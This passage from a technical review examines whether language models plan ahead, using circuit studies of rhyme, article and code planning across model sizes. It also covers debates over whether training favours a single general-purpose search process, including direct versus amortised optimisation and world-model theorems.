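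Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They chose candidates by how strongly each head attended from the line break to the last word, and three of the five attended to almost nothing else. To isolate this route, they ran the "doom" prompt with only the last word's activity replaced, recorded what the heads wrote at the line break, and inserted that output into a normal "doom" run. With all five heads, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Neither random sets of heads nor MLP blocks had any effect.

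The heads seem to work as a group. In a simpler version of the experiment, patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, while patching five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. Only five pairs of prompts were tested, so it is uncertain whether the same heads handle every rhyme.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues found planning in every model they tested, while Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in only one of 14. Their measurements agree much better than their conclusions. Maar and colleagues could steer all their models at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found their one planning site in Gemma 3 27B, and they did not test Gemma 2 9B.

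The choice of intervention doesn't explain the difference either. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering, intervening at the line break in Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40. They still found no effect at the line break in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

The standard for planning differs. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning ahead if activity at an earlier token represents the rhyme and later controls it. The last word of the first line easily meets this standard, because its sound determines what the second line has to rhyme with, but it would also meet it in a model that improvised. Such a model could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, attend to "wing" at the end of the first line just before the last word, and output "sing". Steering the activity at "wing" towards "-ight" would change that output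 too, almost as if the prompt had been edited.

By itself, steering at the last word is therefore weak evidence of planning. The case that these models plan depends on the regeneration test and the changes in wording before the rhyme.

Ma and Rui instead ask whether the model moves the rhyme to a separate site before the second line begins, and uses it from there. This is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. But their test counts only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether Gemma-3-27B also adapts the words leading up to it. Nor do the null results show that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B improvise. A model could look back at the first line partway through the second and then choose a phrase that leads to a rhyme, without ever storing a plan at the line break. (Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters do look back near the end of the line,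 but with little sign of backward planning.)

Even Gemma 3 27B can plan a rhyme without attending to the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still planned well with only one blocked, but failed with both blocked. Its regeneration scores were highest with neither blocked. The last word can apparently serve as a backup, which patching one token at a time would not reveal.

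### How far size explains the difference

In small models, the line break seems to have little to do with the rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) studied four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin added a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break before the last line of a poem. In Gemma 2 2B, the intervention was strong enough to make the word open the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change to match it. One typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

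Jacopin's steering features promote particular output words, so they may have been the wrong ones for changing a plan. To get around this, Jacopin replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activity at the line break, at every layer, with activity from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could produce. The activity at the line break differed between the two poems, so it contained information about the word to rhyme with, but the model didn't use that information for the rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation of it.

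Jacopin also criticises the way Maar and colleagues compared models, because multiplying every steering vector by 1.5 doesn't push every model equally hard. The vectors have a length of 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. This is a good reason not to conclude much from small differences between models in how well steering works. The problem matters less for locating the plan, since patching needs no multiplier and gives the same location for the largest models.

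No size threshold separates the models that use the line break from those that don't, so size doesn't appear to determine the mechanism. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B use it, but Gemma-3-12B doesn't, and neither do Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which are larger than both. This comparison leaves out Haiku because Anthropic has not published its size.

The way models split text into tokens may also contribute to the handoff, but it can't produce it alone. Gemma-3 treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one. But the smaller Gemma-3 models split text the same way as the 27-billion-parameter one and don't use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open what in Gemma-3-27B's architecture or training is responsible.

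Even for this one task, Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 have not converged on a single mechanism as they have grown. At around 4 billion parameters, all three families take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Among the largest models, Qwen3 and Llama-3 still do this, but Gemma-3 has developed a second site.

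## Whether different planning tasks use the same circuit

Model families differ even in how they handle a rhyme, so the fairest way to test whether planning tasks share a circuit is to compare several tasks within the same models. Hanna and Ameisen did this with five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and concluded that the models don't use one circuit for all planning. They have good evidence that the models plan on some tasks and not on others, but much weaker evidence that the planning circuits are separate, and later work has only partly filled that gap.

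### Choosing a word to fit a later one

In three of the tasks, the model has to choose between two forms of a small word, and the right form depends on a later word.

| Choice | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458 |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 |
| el / la (Spanish "the") | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo ("the octopus") | 411 |

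In each task, the models default to one form, so the other form is the better test. All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest never chose "an", the middle two sometimes did, and the largest chose it in over 80% of the sentences that needed it. Smaller models could handle "is", and the 8-billion-parameter model got it right every time. No model chose "la" correctly in more than 60% of cases, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese.

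The small models could calculate the number but failed to use it to choose the verb that came before it. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, these models wrote the right number even when the verb was wrong, which produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model was much less accurate after a wrong verb, because it tended to pick a number that agreed with the verb.

In the sentence about financial records, this largest model has "accountant" features active at the word "is", before it writes the article, and these activate features that promote "an". To find such planning features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activate them most.

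They then switched these features off in sentences a model had got right, and multiplied their activity by five in sentences it had got wrong. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a". That makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and the noun features matter only when they push it towards "an". Boosting the same number of randomly chosen active features didn't help.

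Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they already have usable connections from the noun to the article. They seem to fail partly because they don't activate the noun features enough. When they wrongly write "a", far fewer planning features are active than when they correctly write "an". Hanna and Ameisen call the circuits in these models nascent. The circuit for this task appears to get stronger as the models grow, and there is no sign that a different one replaces it.

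### Two simpler explanations

The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, with no separate step from the noun to its article, because the direction they add to the residual stream happens to resemble the one for "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again but held all the model's other features at their normal values. Most of the benefit disappeared, and the boost now hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the planning features' useful effect must therefore pass through the intermediate features that promote "an".

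The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. This explanation is hard to rule out for articles, but it is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left". The circuit there has the same general structure, with features for the number 1 activating features that promote "is".

The circuits for choosing Chinese measure words partly follow the same outline. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences and replaced the planning features in one with those from another. This produced the other sentence's measure word from about 20% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Holding later features fixed roughly halved the effect, so part of it again passes through later features. But the circuits often had no visible feature for the particular measure word,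 only one for measure words in general.

This suggests that the second stage may differ even between closely related tasks. Alternatively, the transcoders may have missed features that exist.

### Couplets, where the models mostly look back

In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete couplets from 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

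The larger models write most of the second line with little planning, and the rhyming circuit becomes active only near the end. Features for "near the end of a line of verse" then cause attention heads to attend to the last word of the first line. The heads carry forward information about that word's sound, and the model picks a word to match. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two words too soon. When they suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that they had all rhymed correctly before.

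Researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme-sound features at the end of a couplet's first line and adding those of another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is well below their normal rhyming rate but enough to show that the features influence the rhyme.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen used the lines that the models had written under this steering. If a model had adapted its line to the new rhyme, that line should be easier to finish with the new rhyme than the original line. They removed the last word from both lines and had the model complete each one, still steering towards the new rhyme. The model did equally well with both. Without steering, it finished the steered lines with the *old* rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the wording of the lines but had not clearly made them better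 suited to the new rhyme.

Maar and colleagues' regeneration test gave a more positive result for the same family, but it could pick up a short build-up to any word with the right sound. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass because it checks whether one line prepares for a given rhyme better than another does. Both results fit a model that prepares the last few words of a line but not the whole line.

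### Moving a feature from verse into prose

A minority of couplets showed signs of planning for a particular word. In the largest model, for example, a feature that promotes "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen took features like this from the couplet circuits and boosted them while the models continued sentences from simple children's stories.

One story normally continued with a girl who saw a cat and followed it. Boosting the "night" feature made the model write that she "saw a cat in the night" instead. Boosting a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". The models wrote words that lead up to the target word as well as the target word itself.

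This is the closest the study comes to a transfer test, because boosting features found in one task helps produce both a target word and the wording that leads up to it in another. It suggests that some of the machinery for leading up to a word isn't confined to verse. But the effect was unreliable. Hanna and Ameisen found that even with the largest model, only 10% of outputs contained the target word, remained coherent and also adapted the wording before the target. A person judged the adaptation by comparing the steered text with the normal continuation, on a sample of 100 outputs per model. The experiment also shows only what boosting these features can produce, and the models may not use them when they write prose normally.

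Features from the article task transferred less well. Boosting them in stories often made a model write the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. So boosting a noun feature doesn't by itself trigger a general procedure for preparing the noun's context. That preparation seems to depend on what else the model is doing.

### The case for piecemeal planning

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of "a unified mechanism". In their account, a model learns to plan for a task when doing so reduces its training loss enough to justify the capacity it uses. Models therefore learn to plan for common and simple tasks first, and larger models have room for more tasks. They propose that the resulting circuits often follow one motif rather than forming a shared planner. In this motif, features for a planned word activate later features that arrange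 the words before it.

The order in which the abilities appear supports the behavioural part of this. The 8-billion-parameter model has mastered "is" but not "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model has mastered both but does little planning in couplets. If a single general planner had appeared at some size, we might expect these abilities to have appeared together.

Further training also affects the tasks differently. Qwen-3 comes in base models, trained only to predict text, and versions trained further to follow instructions. The base models were slightly better at "an", while the instruction-trained ones were much better at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reflects the training data, because the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction training emphasises. The base models could also do the arithmetic, so their weakness was in using the answer to choose the verb.

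Another experiment shows how easy it is to overestimate the range of tasks that involve planning. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a small classifier could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the end of the prompt. They then replaced that activity, at every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model wrote the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, so the activity that predicted the animal mostly did not determine it.

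### How well the comparison supports separate circuits

These results concern which tasks a model plans for. They don't settle whether those tasks use the same circuit, because a model with a single planner could still fail to use it on some tasks. It might not recognise that a couplet calls for planning, or be unable to represent the target early enough.

Hanna and Ameisen compared the circuits mainly by inspection. They grouped similar features, labeled each group and looked at how the groups were connected. This is a sensible way to find a motif but a poor way to find shared parts, because the features for "accountant" and for the number 1 will have different labels even if the same attention heads process both. The tracing method also holds attention fixed, so it would miss any shared machinery that determines where heads attend. They did not report how much the circuits for different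 tasks overlap, or test whether one task's circuit could perform another task.

Their clearest contrast is between articles and couplets, which they say have distinct mechanisms. But by their own tests, the couplet circuit does little backward planning and mostly looks back at earlier text, so this contrast can't show whether two circuits that both plan would be separate. Articles and verbs are a better comparison because the larger models plan for both, and there the circuits look alike.

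No one has ablated a planner found on one of these tasks and measured the damage to the others. The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen switched off would not be much use for this, because they found that these features represent particular words, even in texts that involve no planning. Switching off "accountant" should not stop a model from planning for "rabbit", even if one mechanism plans for both. The experiment would need to target parts that matter across many target words, such as attention heads or features that respond whenever there is a target word. Hanna and Ameisen did not find such a feature with their method, though the models may have one.

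The training-loss explanation is also a hypothesis. Hanna and Ameisen did not measure how often each task appears in the training data or follow the circuits through training. They traced no model larger than 14 billion parameters. If planners merge only once a model has several that work well, these models may be too small for merging to occur.

### Planning and improvising on similar coding problems

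A small model may not plan consistently within one kind of task. Besides the carrot couplet, Nainani and colleagues studied simple Python problems in Gemma 2 2B, using the same criteria for planning. They took the first 60 problems that the instruction-trained version solved. The model planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and the other 36 did not get a clear label.

In one problem, the model had to write a function that sorts pairs by their second value, which is element 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, features for the later "1" were already active. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, so the "1" never appeared and the program failed its test. The model wrote the comma because more instructions had to follow, much as a model writes "an" because "accountant" has to follow.

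In another problem, the model has to calculate the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers, which is

$$\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}.$$

Features for the "2" in this formula were active as early as the word "find" in the problem statement. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed them, the model wrote an incorrect recursive function instead of the formula.

The study found no clear rule for when the model plans, and the model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next. This fits the view that planning is patchy, but it isn't evidence of separate circuits. The study labels each case without comparing the circuits behind them, so the 13 planned solutions could share most of their machinery or very little.

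The feature labels are also uncertain, because some features promoted several unrelated words along with one later token and may not have been features for that token. Strong suppression sometimes made the output nonsensical, and the researchers excluded those cases.

The base version of the model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned in many of these cases, but sometimes for the wrong target. On the pyramid problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning that the base model can already do. Choosing a target and carrying out the plan can evidently fail separately, so a model could prepare words by the same procedure across tasks but choose them in different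 ways.

### How far ahead different tasks require a model to plan

Tasks also differ in how far ahead they reward a model for planning. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on different tasks and measured how much their activity while reading a prompt was related to what they did several tokens later. They trained an auxiliary network to compress all the activity on the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, $A$. Another did the same for the final-layer activity at each later token, giving a code $B$. The measure was mutual information,

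$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other, and grows as the codes become better predictors of each other.

In one task, the model continued sentences in an artificial grammar, where the next token depends largely on nearby ones. The mutual information was highest for the first token the model wrote and had dropped to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later.

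The other task was to find a path through a network of numbered points. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2, such as "1 11 8 2". The information did not fade in the same way on this task. On short paths, the activity on the prompt was more closely related to the second intermediate point than to the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to how a person might work backwards from the goal.

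Each problem also had two correct paths and one false one. When a model took one of the correct paths, its activity on the prompt also carried information about the other. With ordinary next-token training, the activity carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the false one on short problems, and about 1.5 times as much on longer ones. The models therefore seem to represent more than one solution.

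This is evidence that training can produce longer or shorter planning horizons depending on what the task requires. It can't show whether a single model would use one planner for both tasks, because each task had its own model. Mutual information also doesn't show causation, so these results don't meet even the forward half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

A difference in planning horizon wouldn't rule out a shared planner either. A route-finding program can plan a trip of two streets or two hundred, doing as much work as the destination requires. A shared planner would need similar flexibility to plan both one word ahead, from "an" to its noun, and several steps ahead along a path.

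### Rhyme and factual recall

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, compared specific parts of Llama 3.2 1B across two tasks, rhyming and recalling a fact. The paper reports the same motif in both, in which early layers determine the answer, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it. Jacopin calls this motif prolepsis.

For rhyming, Jacopin added features for a new rhyme word, suppressed the original rhyme where suitable features existed, and measured which heads' attention changed most. Five heads were in the top ten for at least two of the five prompts. For facts, Jacopin used 89 pairs of prompts and replaced the activity on one prompt's subject with activity from the other prompt. None of the five rhyming heads was among the ten that responded most. The rhyming heads were in the middle layers, and the heads for facts were mostly in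 later ones.

Unrelated circuits would probably show this lack of overlap. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads, so five chosen at random would have about a 91% chance of missing any given set of ten. But five heads are a very small sample of a circuit, and four of the five qualified because of the same two prompts. The leading head was different on every rhyming prompt. If two rhyming prompts have so little in common, a lack of overlap between rhyming and recall doesn't show much about how those tasks differ.

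The lists for single prompts, however, give slight evidence that the tasks share heads. Two random sets of ten heads would share about 0.2 on average, but the list for one rhyming prompt shared three with the list for factual recall. On one prompt, the head that responded most was also the leading head for facts. Jacopin regards this as a general-purpose head that the prompt happened to use. That may be right, but five prompts are too few to tell.

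Another problem is that the comparison with factual recall uses Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the weakest commitment to a rhyme. According to the same paper, this model searches for rhymes without reliably committing to one, while the deeper Gemma 2 2B does commit.

### Jacopin's corrections

Jacopin published the paper in April 2026 and added six corrections in July. The most important correction is about where the intervention worked. Jacopin originally called this location the planning site and presented the finding as a replication of the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the site in Haiku was the line break, while in Jacopin's models it was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, so the revised paper calls it a commitment site.

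Jacopin also withdrew an exploratory analysis that had seemed to detect rhyme features at the last token. The code had read the model's activity from the wrong point, so the apparent detections were artefacts, but none of the interventions depended on them. The paper no longer claims that it was the first to localise planning in this way, that cross-layer transcoders (which imitate MLP blocks across several layers) are needed to see planning, or that a network needs more than 16 layers to commit. It now presents the last of these as a hypothesis based on two models. The remaining corrections fix three citations, relabel some figures that had mixed typical and best results, and define "prolepsis" more carefully.

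The stress test that Jacopin published later in 2026 raises further doubts about the rhyming half of the comparison. In all 247 combinations of prompt and rhyme word where the intervention had a clear effect, that effect was strongest at the last token. In a control, randomly chosen features also promoted their own words most strongly at that token in 25 of 30 draws, though far more weakly. Almost any intervention seems to influence the next word most at the last token. The rhyme features that the intervention was supposed to suppress were already inactive there, so it did not remove an existing plan.

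Jacopin's simplest reading is that these small models improvise. If so, the comparison is between recalling a fact and choosing a rhyme at the last moment, and neither is planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it.

The motif is also too broad to show that two tasks plan in the same way, since it covers both recalling a fact and choosing a rhyme. Jacopin acknowledges that transformers may tend to keep an answer once it is well established, because later layers only add to the residual stream. The evidence for early commitment to facts has a similar weakness. Replacing the activity on the subject in the first four layers changed the answer in 22.5% of cases, while replacing it in the last four never did. This would also happen if attention heads had already copied the information to the end of the prompt, where a later layer could still revise it.

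### Evidence from larger models

No published study seems to have compared planning circuits across domains in a model larger than 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui located a planning site in Gemma-3-27B, but only for rhyme.

Behavioural tests can cover larger and newer models because they don't require tracing a circuit. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applied statistical models of test scores to a benchmark of eight planning tasks. Two abilities explained the answers better than one. The first mattered for checking which actions are possible, what they lead to and whether a plan works, and the second for finding which facts can ever become true and which must become true on the way to a goal. The paper takes this as evidence against a single general planning ability, which would mean that tasks differ only in difficulty and that a model good at one should tend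 to be good at the rest.

This is consistent with partly separate planners, but the abilities could also vary separately if the tasks shared a planner and needed different knowledge to set up the problem or read off the answer.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that the missing ablation experiment is feasible in much larger models, though they tested other tasks. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, covering language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then replaced those neurons' activity with activity from an altered version of the prompt and measured accuracy on every other task.

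Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Neurons for language tasks were the most selective, with accuracy falling by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. The sets of neurons overlapped by 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. Two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share some neurons.

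The tasks don't test latent planning, so the results are not direct evidence about planners. But they show that large, capable models can use mostly separate machinery for quite different kinds of work. If planning followed the same pattern, choosing "an" and choosing "is" might share much of their machinery because both are language tasks, while planning a program would use mostly different neurons. A general planner would serve all of these domains, so ablating it should harm planning in each of them.

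## The argument that capable systems need general-purpose search

The planning circuits researchers have traced so far look mostly narrow. The argument for expecting a general planner anyway is about what training should produce once a network has to solve many kinds of problems. johnswentworth set out a detailed version in 2022.

### Goals inside goals

The search process that johnswentworth has in mind works mostly on parts of a problem. People often picture search as listing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, but that quickly becomes impractical. A trip with ten decisions and five options for each has nearly ten million possible plans.

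To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, a route-finding algorithm looks for routes to places on the way, such as San Francisco or Portland. Finding each of these routes is also a route-finding problem, so the algorithm can run again with a different start and destination. The algorithm can only be reused this way if it accepts the destination as an input, because a procedure hard-wired for Seattle couldn't plan the stretch that ends in Portland. On this argument, retargetability is useful even to a system whose final goal never changes.

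Subproblems also come in many kinds. Someone organising a conference has to stay within a budget, find a date, book a room and persuade speakers to come. A planner built for only one of these tasks would be little help with the others.

### Making heuristics to order

Efficient search needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look first, and these are usually specialised. Straight-line distance helps in planning a road trip but not in moderating an online debate. If every task needed its own hand-built heuristics, a general planner would be little more than a collection of narrow ones.

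One answer is that general methods can generate heuristics. The best-understood of these methods is relaxation, which means ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the solution as a guide to the full one. Suppose a person needs to buy frozen food this week and has 600 combinations to choose from, made up of 50 possible hours and 12 shops. They first ignore everything except their calendar, and find only three free hours. Then they bring back the constraint that frozen food has to go straight home, which leaves Thursday evening. Now they can pick the shop nearest to where they will be on Thursday, without comparing most of the 600 combinations.

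The same method works for a maze. If the solver ignores the walls, the shortest path from any point $n$ to the exit is a straight line, whose length $h(n)$ is easy to calculate. The search algorithm A* adds this to the distance already travelled, $g(n)$, and explores the points with the lowest total first:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n).$$

Removing walls cannot lengthen the best path, so $h(n)$ never overestimates the distance left. Relaxation is not specific to shopping or mazes, but Leon Lang, commenting on the essay, points out that the problem must already be divided into constraints that the solver can drop.

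johnswentworth's other answer is that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person does well to find a free slot first whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday, because their lack of time constrains all three. A planner could therefore reuse one set of heuristics for many goals. This is less true in some domains. A chess engine's rules for judging who is winning would be of little use if the aim became to keep as many pawns as possible.

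### Whether training favours compact solutions

So far the argument suggests that general search is possible and useful, but not that a network would have only one planner. A network could also accept a broad range of goals if it had a separate planner for each kind of problem and some way of choosing among them. The argument for a single planner also depends on the claim that training favours compact solutions.

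Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. A solution that needs only some of the weights leaves the rest free to vary, so it takes up a larger share of the possible settings and training is more likely to find it. johnswentworth takes this idea from earlier work on learned optimisation. When training problems are varied, a few general procedures should need fewer weights than a long list of specialised ones, provided the architecture can express them.

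Thane Ruthenis suggested another pressure, which johnswentworth agreed was missing from the essay. Agents often face new situations, for which they can't have memorised a response. If failure is fatal, selection favours generality directly, whether or not the general solution is compact.

Ivan Vendrov disputes the compactness claim for present-day training. Developers commonly use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and Vendrov argues that this favours small weights over short descriptions. For example, if a signal needs a total strength of 2, a single weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while four parallel weights of 0.5 add only 1, despite taking longer to describe. Weight decay therefore might not eliminate duplicate planners, although Vendrov also cites an experiment in which it slowly favoured a general algorithm over memorised answers.

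Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be closer than they look. Bushnaq sketched a calculation in which networks with fewer independent features sit in broader regions of good solutions, and limiting the information passed between parts of a network should reduce the number of features. Vendrov agreed that whether the two pressures are roughly equivalent would be a crux of their disagreement.

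They also disagreed about distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Vendrov argued that if most of GPT-3's weights were free to vary, a model with a tenth or a hundredth as many weights should be able to copy it, but in practice performance dropped dramatically beyond about a twofold reduction. Bushnaq answered that having half the directions free would already be a large effect. The free directions might also be combinations of weights, which developers couldn't remove one weight at a time. The factor of two was a rough estimate from 2022, so it is weak evidence either way.

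### Searching with a fixed number of layers

Vendrov conceded much of the rest, and considered the existence of general methods for generating heuristics a strong reason to expect training to produce something like A*. Vendrov thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly. A standard transformer can't do this while producing a single token. If it solves one subproblem in layer 10 and needs the result to solve another in layer 20, it must have learned the procedure twice.

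This complicates the search for a merger. Recursive search inside a transformer might look like a shared motif, with similar copies of a procedure in successive layers, even if all the copies served one general planner. (Each token a model writes also becomes part of its next input, so reasoning in text gives it a kind of recurrence.)

Researchers have begun to revisit recurrent designs. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before producing an output. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares seven ways of looping in models with 70 to 500 million parameters, and the benefits persist as the models get larger. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that a looped block can solve harder graph problems than those it was trained on if it runs more loops, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the training problems and the number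 of loops used in training.

A looped model can use the same weights for different computations. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a model that had to follow eight steps of a path in six loops. It advanced at an irregular pace, and its algorithm could differ from one loop to the next. Similarly, two planning tasks could use identical parts of a network (a Jaccard overlap of 1) but reach their plans by different procedures.

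Critics also object that search takes a lot of computation. A short program can run for a very long time, but a transformer does a fixed amount of work in each layer. Any layers it uses to compare plans are unavailable for other work, so stored computations for particular situations may give better results for the same amount of computation. Search would then be useful mainly where there are few regularities to exploit, such as mazes with a new random layout each time.

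johnswentworth treats storing the solutions to common subproblems as a standard way to speed up general search. The two sides might therefore describe the same network differently. For the question of merging, what matters is whether one process draws on all the stored solutions or each works alone.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge gave names to the two alternatives in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimiser works out its answer when it meets a problem. In situation $s$, it compares actions by their reward $R$ and chooses

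$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a).$$

An amortised optimiser does most of the work in advance. Training finds parameters $\phi$ for a function that reproduces good answers across a dataset $D$,

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\phi(s),\,a\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. On a new problem, the system just computes $f_{\phi^*}(s)$.

A commenter on the post gives an example from chatbots. Developers often train a reward model to score answers. They can have the chatbot write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimisation. Or they can use the scores to train the chatbot until its first answer is usually good, which is amortised optimisation. If they later want a different kind of answer, the first system only needs a new reward model, while the second needs more training.

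Millidge argues that a forward pass of fixed length, without recurrence or branching, makes it hard for a network to contain a powerful direct optimiser. Another commenter calls this overconfident because nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs.

Planning circuits like those found so far could be entirely amortised. A model can learn that "accountant" takes "an" without comparing alternatives and still meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning. Amortised systems can also be retargetable. If the learned function takes a goal $g$ as well as a situation, $f_\phi(s,g)$, and training covers enough goals, one circuit could plan for all of them without searching. Amortised systems and direct optimisers would differ on goals unlike any in training, where a direct optimiser needs only a way to predict and score outcomes.

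### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This claim is related to johnswentworth's but weaker.

The environment has a finite number of states, and an action in one state leads to another state with a fixed probability $p$. The agent can see the whole state and can reach any state from any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

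Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each of these probabilities, with an error of no more than

$$|\hat{p} - p|_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and about 0.06 when $n$ is 201. The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

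The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. In simplified form, the agent takes an action 100 times, and it must choose at the start whether success means reaching a certain state more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. If its choice switches when $k$ reaches about 30, the probability that the action leads to that state must be about 0.3.

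Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the behaviour of even an optimal agent of this kind. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the probability estimates derived from their behaviour still became more accurate as they learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

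Richens and colleagues note that their theorem does not show that an agent plans with its world model. In principle, an enormous table of the best action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could work out the probabilities from the table, though nothing in it predicts or searches. More capable agents must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment, but need not keep it in one place.

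Several planners could use the same knowledge. An ambulance service and a parcel company can rely on the same street map but choose routes with separate software. In a language model, separate planning circuits might likewise draw on the same knowledge of what words mean or what a line of code does.

### Transformers trained to search

The theorem does not show what happens inside a network, but researchers can train a transformer to search and then examine it. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, did this with graphs of points joined by one-way connections. Each prompt gave the connections, a start and a goal, and the model had to name the next point on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by the lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model has to search before it can tell the right next point from a wrong one.

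Simple random graphs usually have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and a model trained on them did badly on harder problems. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs with an even spread of lookaheads and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer model trained on these solved nearly every test problem.

Researchers traced which attention operations affected the model's answer. They found that the model's activity at each point stores a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If point 1 leads to point 3, and point 3 leads to point 5, a layer can record that point 1 leads to point 5. The distance covered can double at every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps.

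This shows that a transformer can learn to do retargetable search in a single forward pass, without recurrence, at least for graphs. The process is quite different from the one johnswentworth describes, because the model searches from every point at once, without choosing subproblems, and each layer performs its own merging step.

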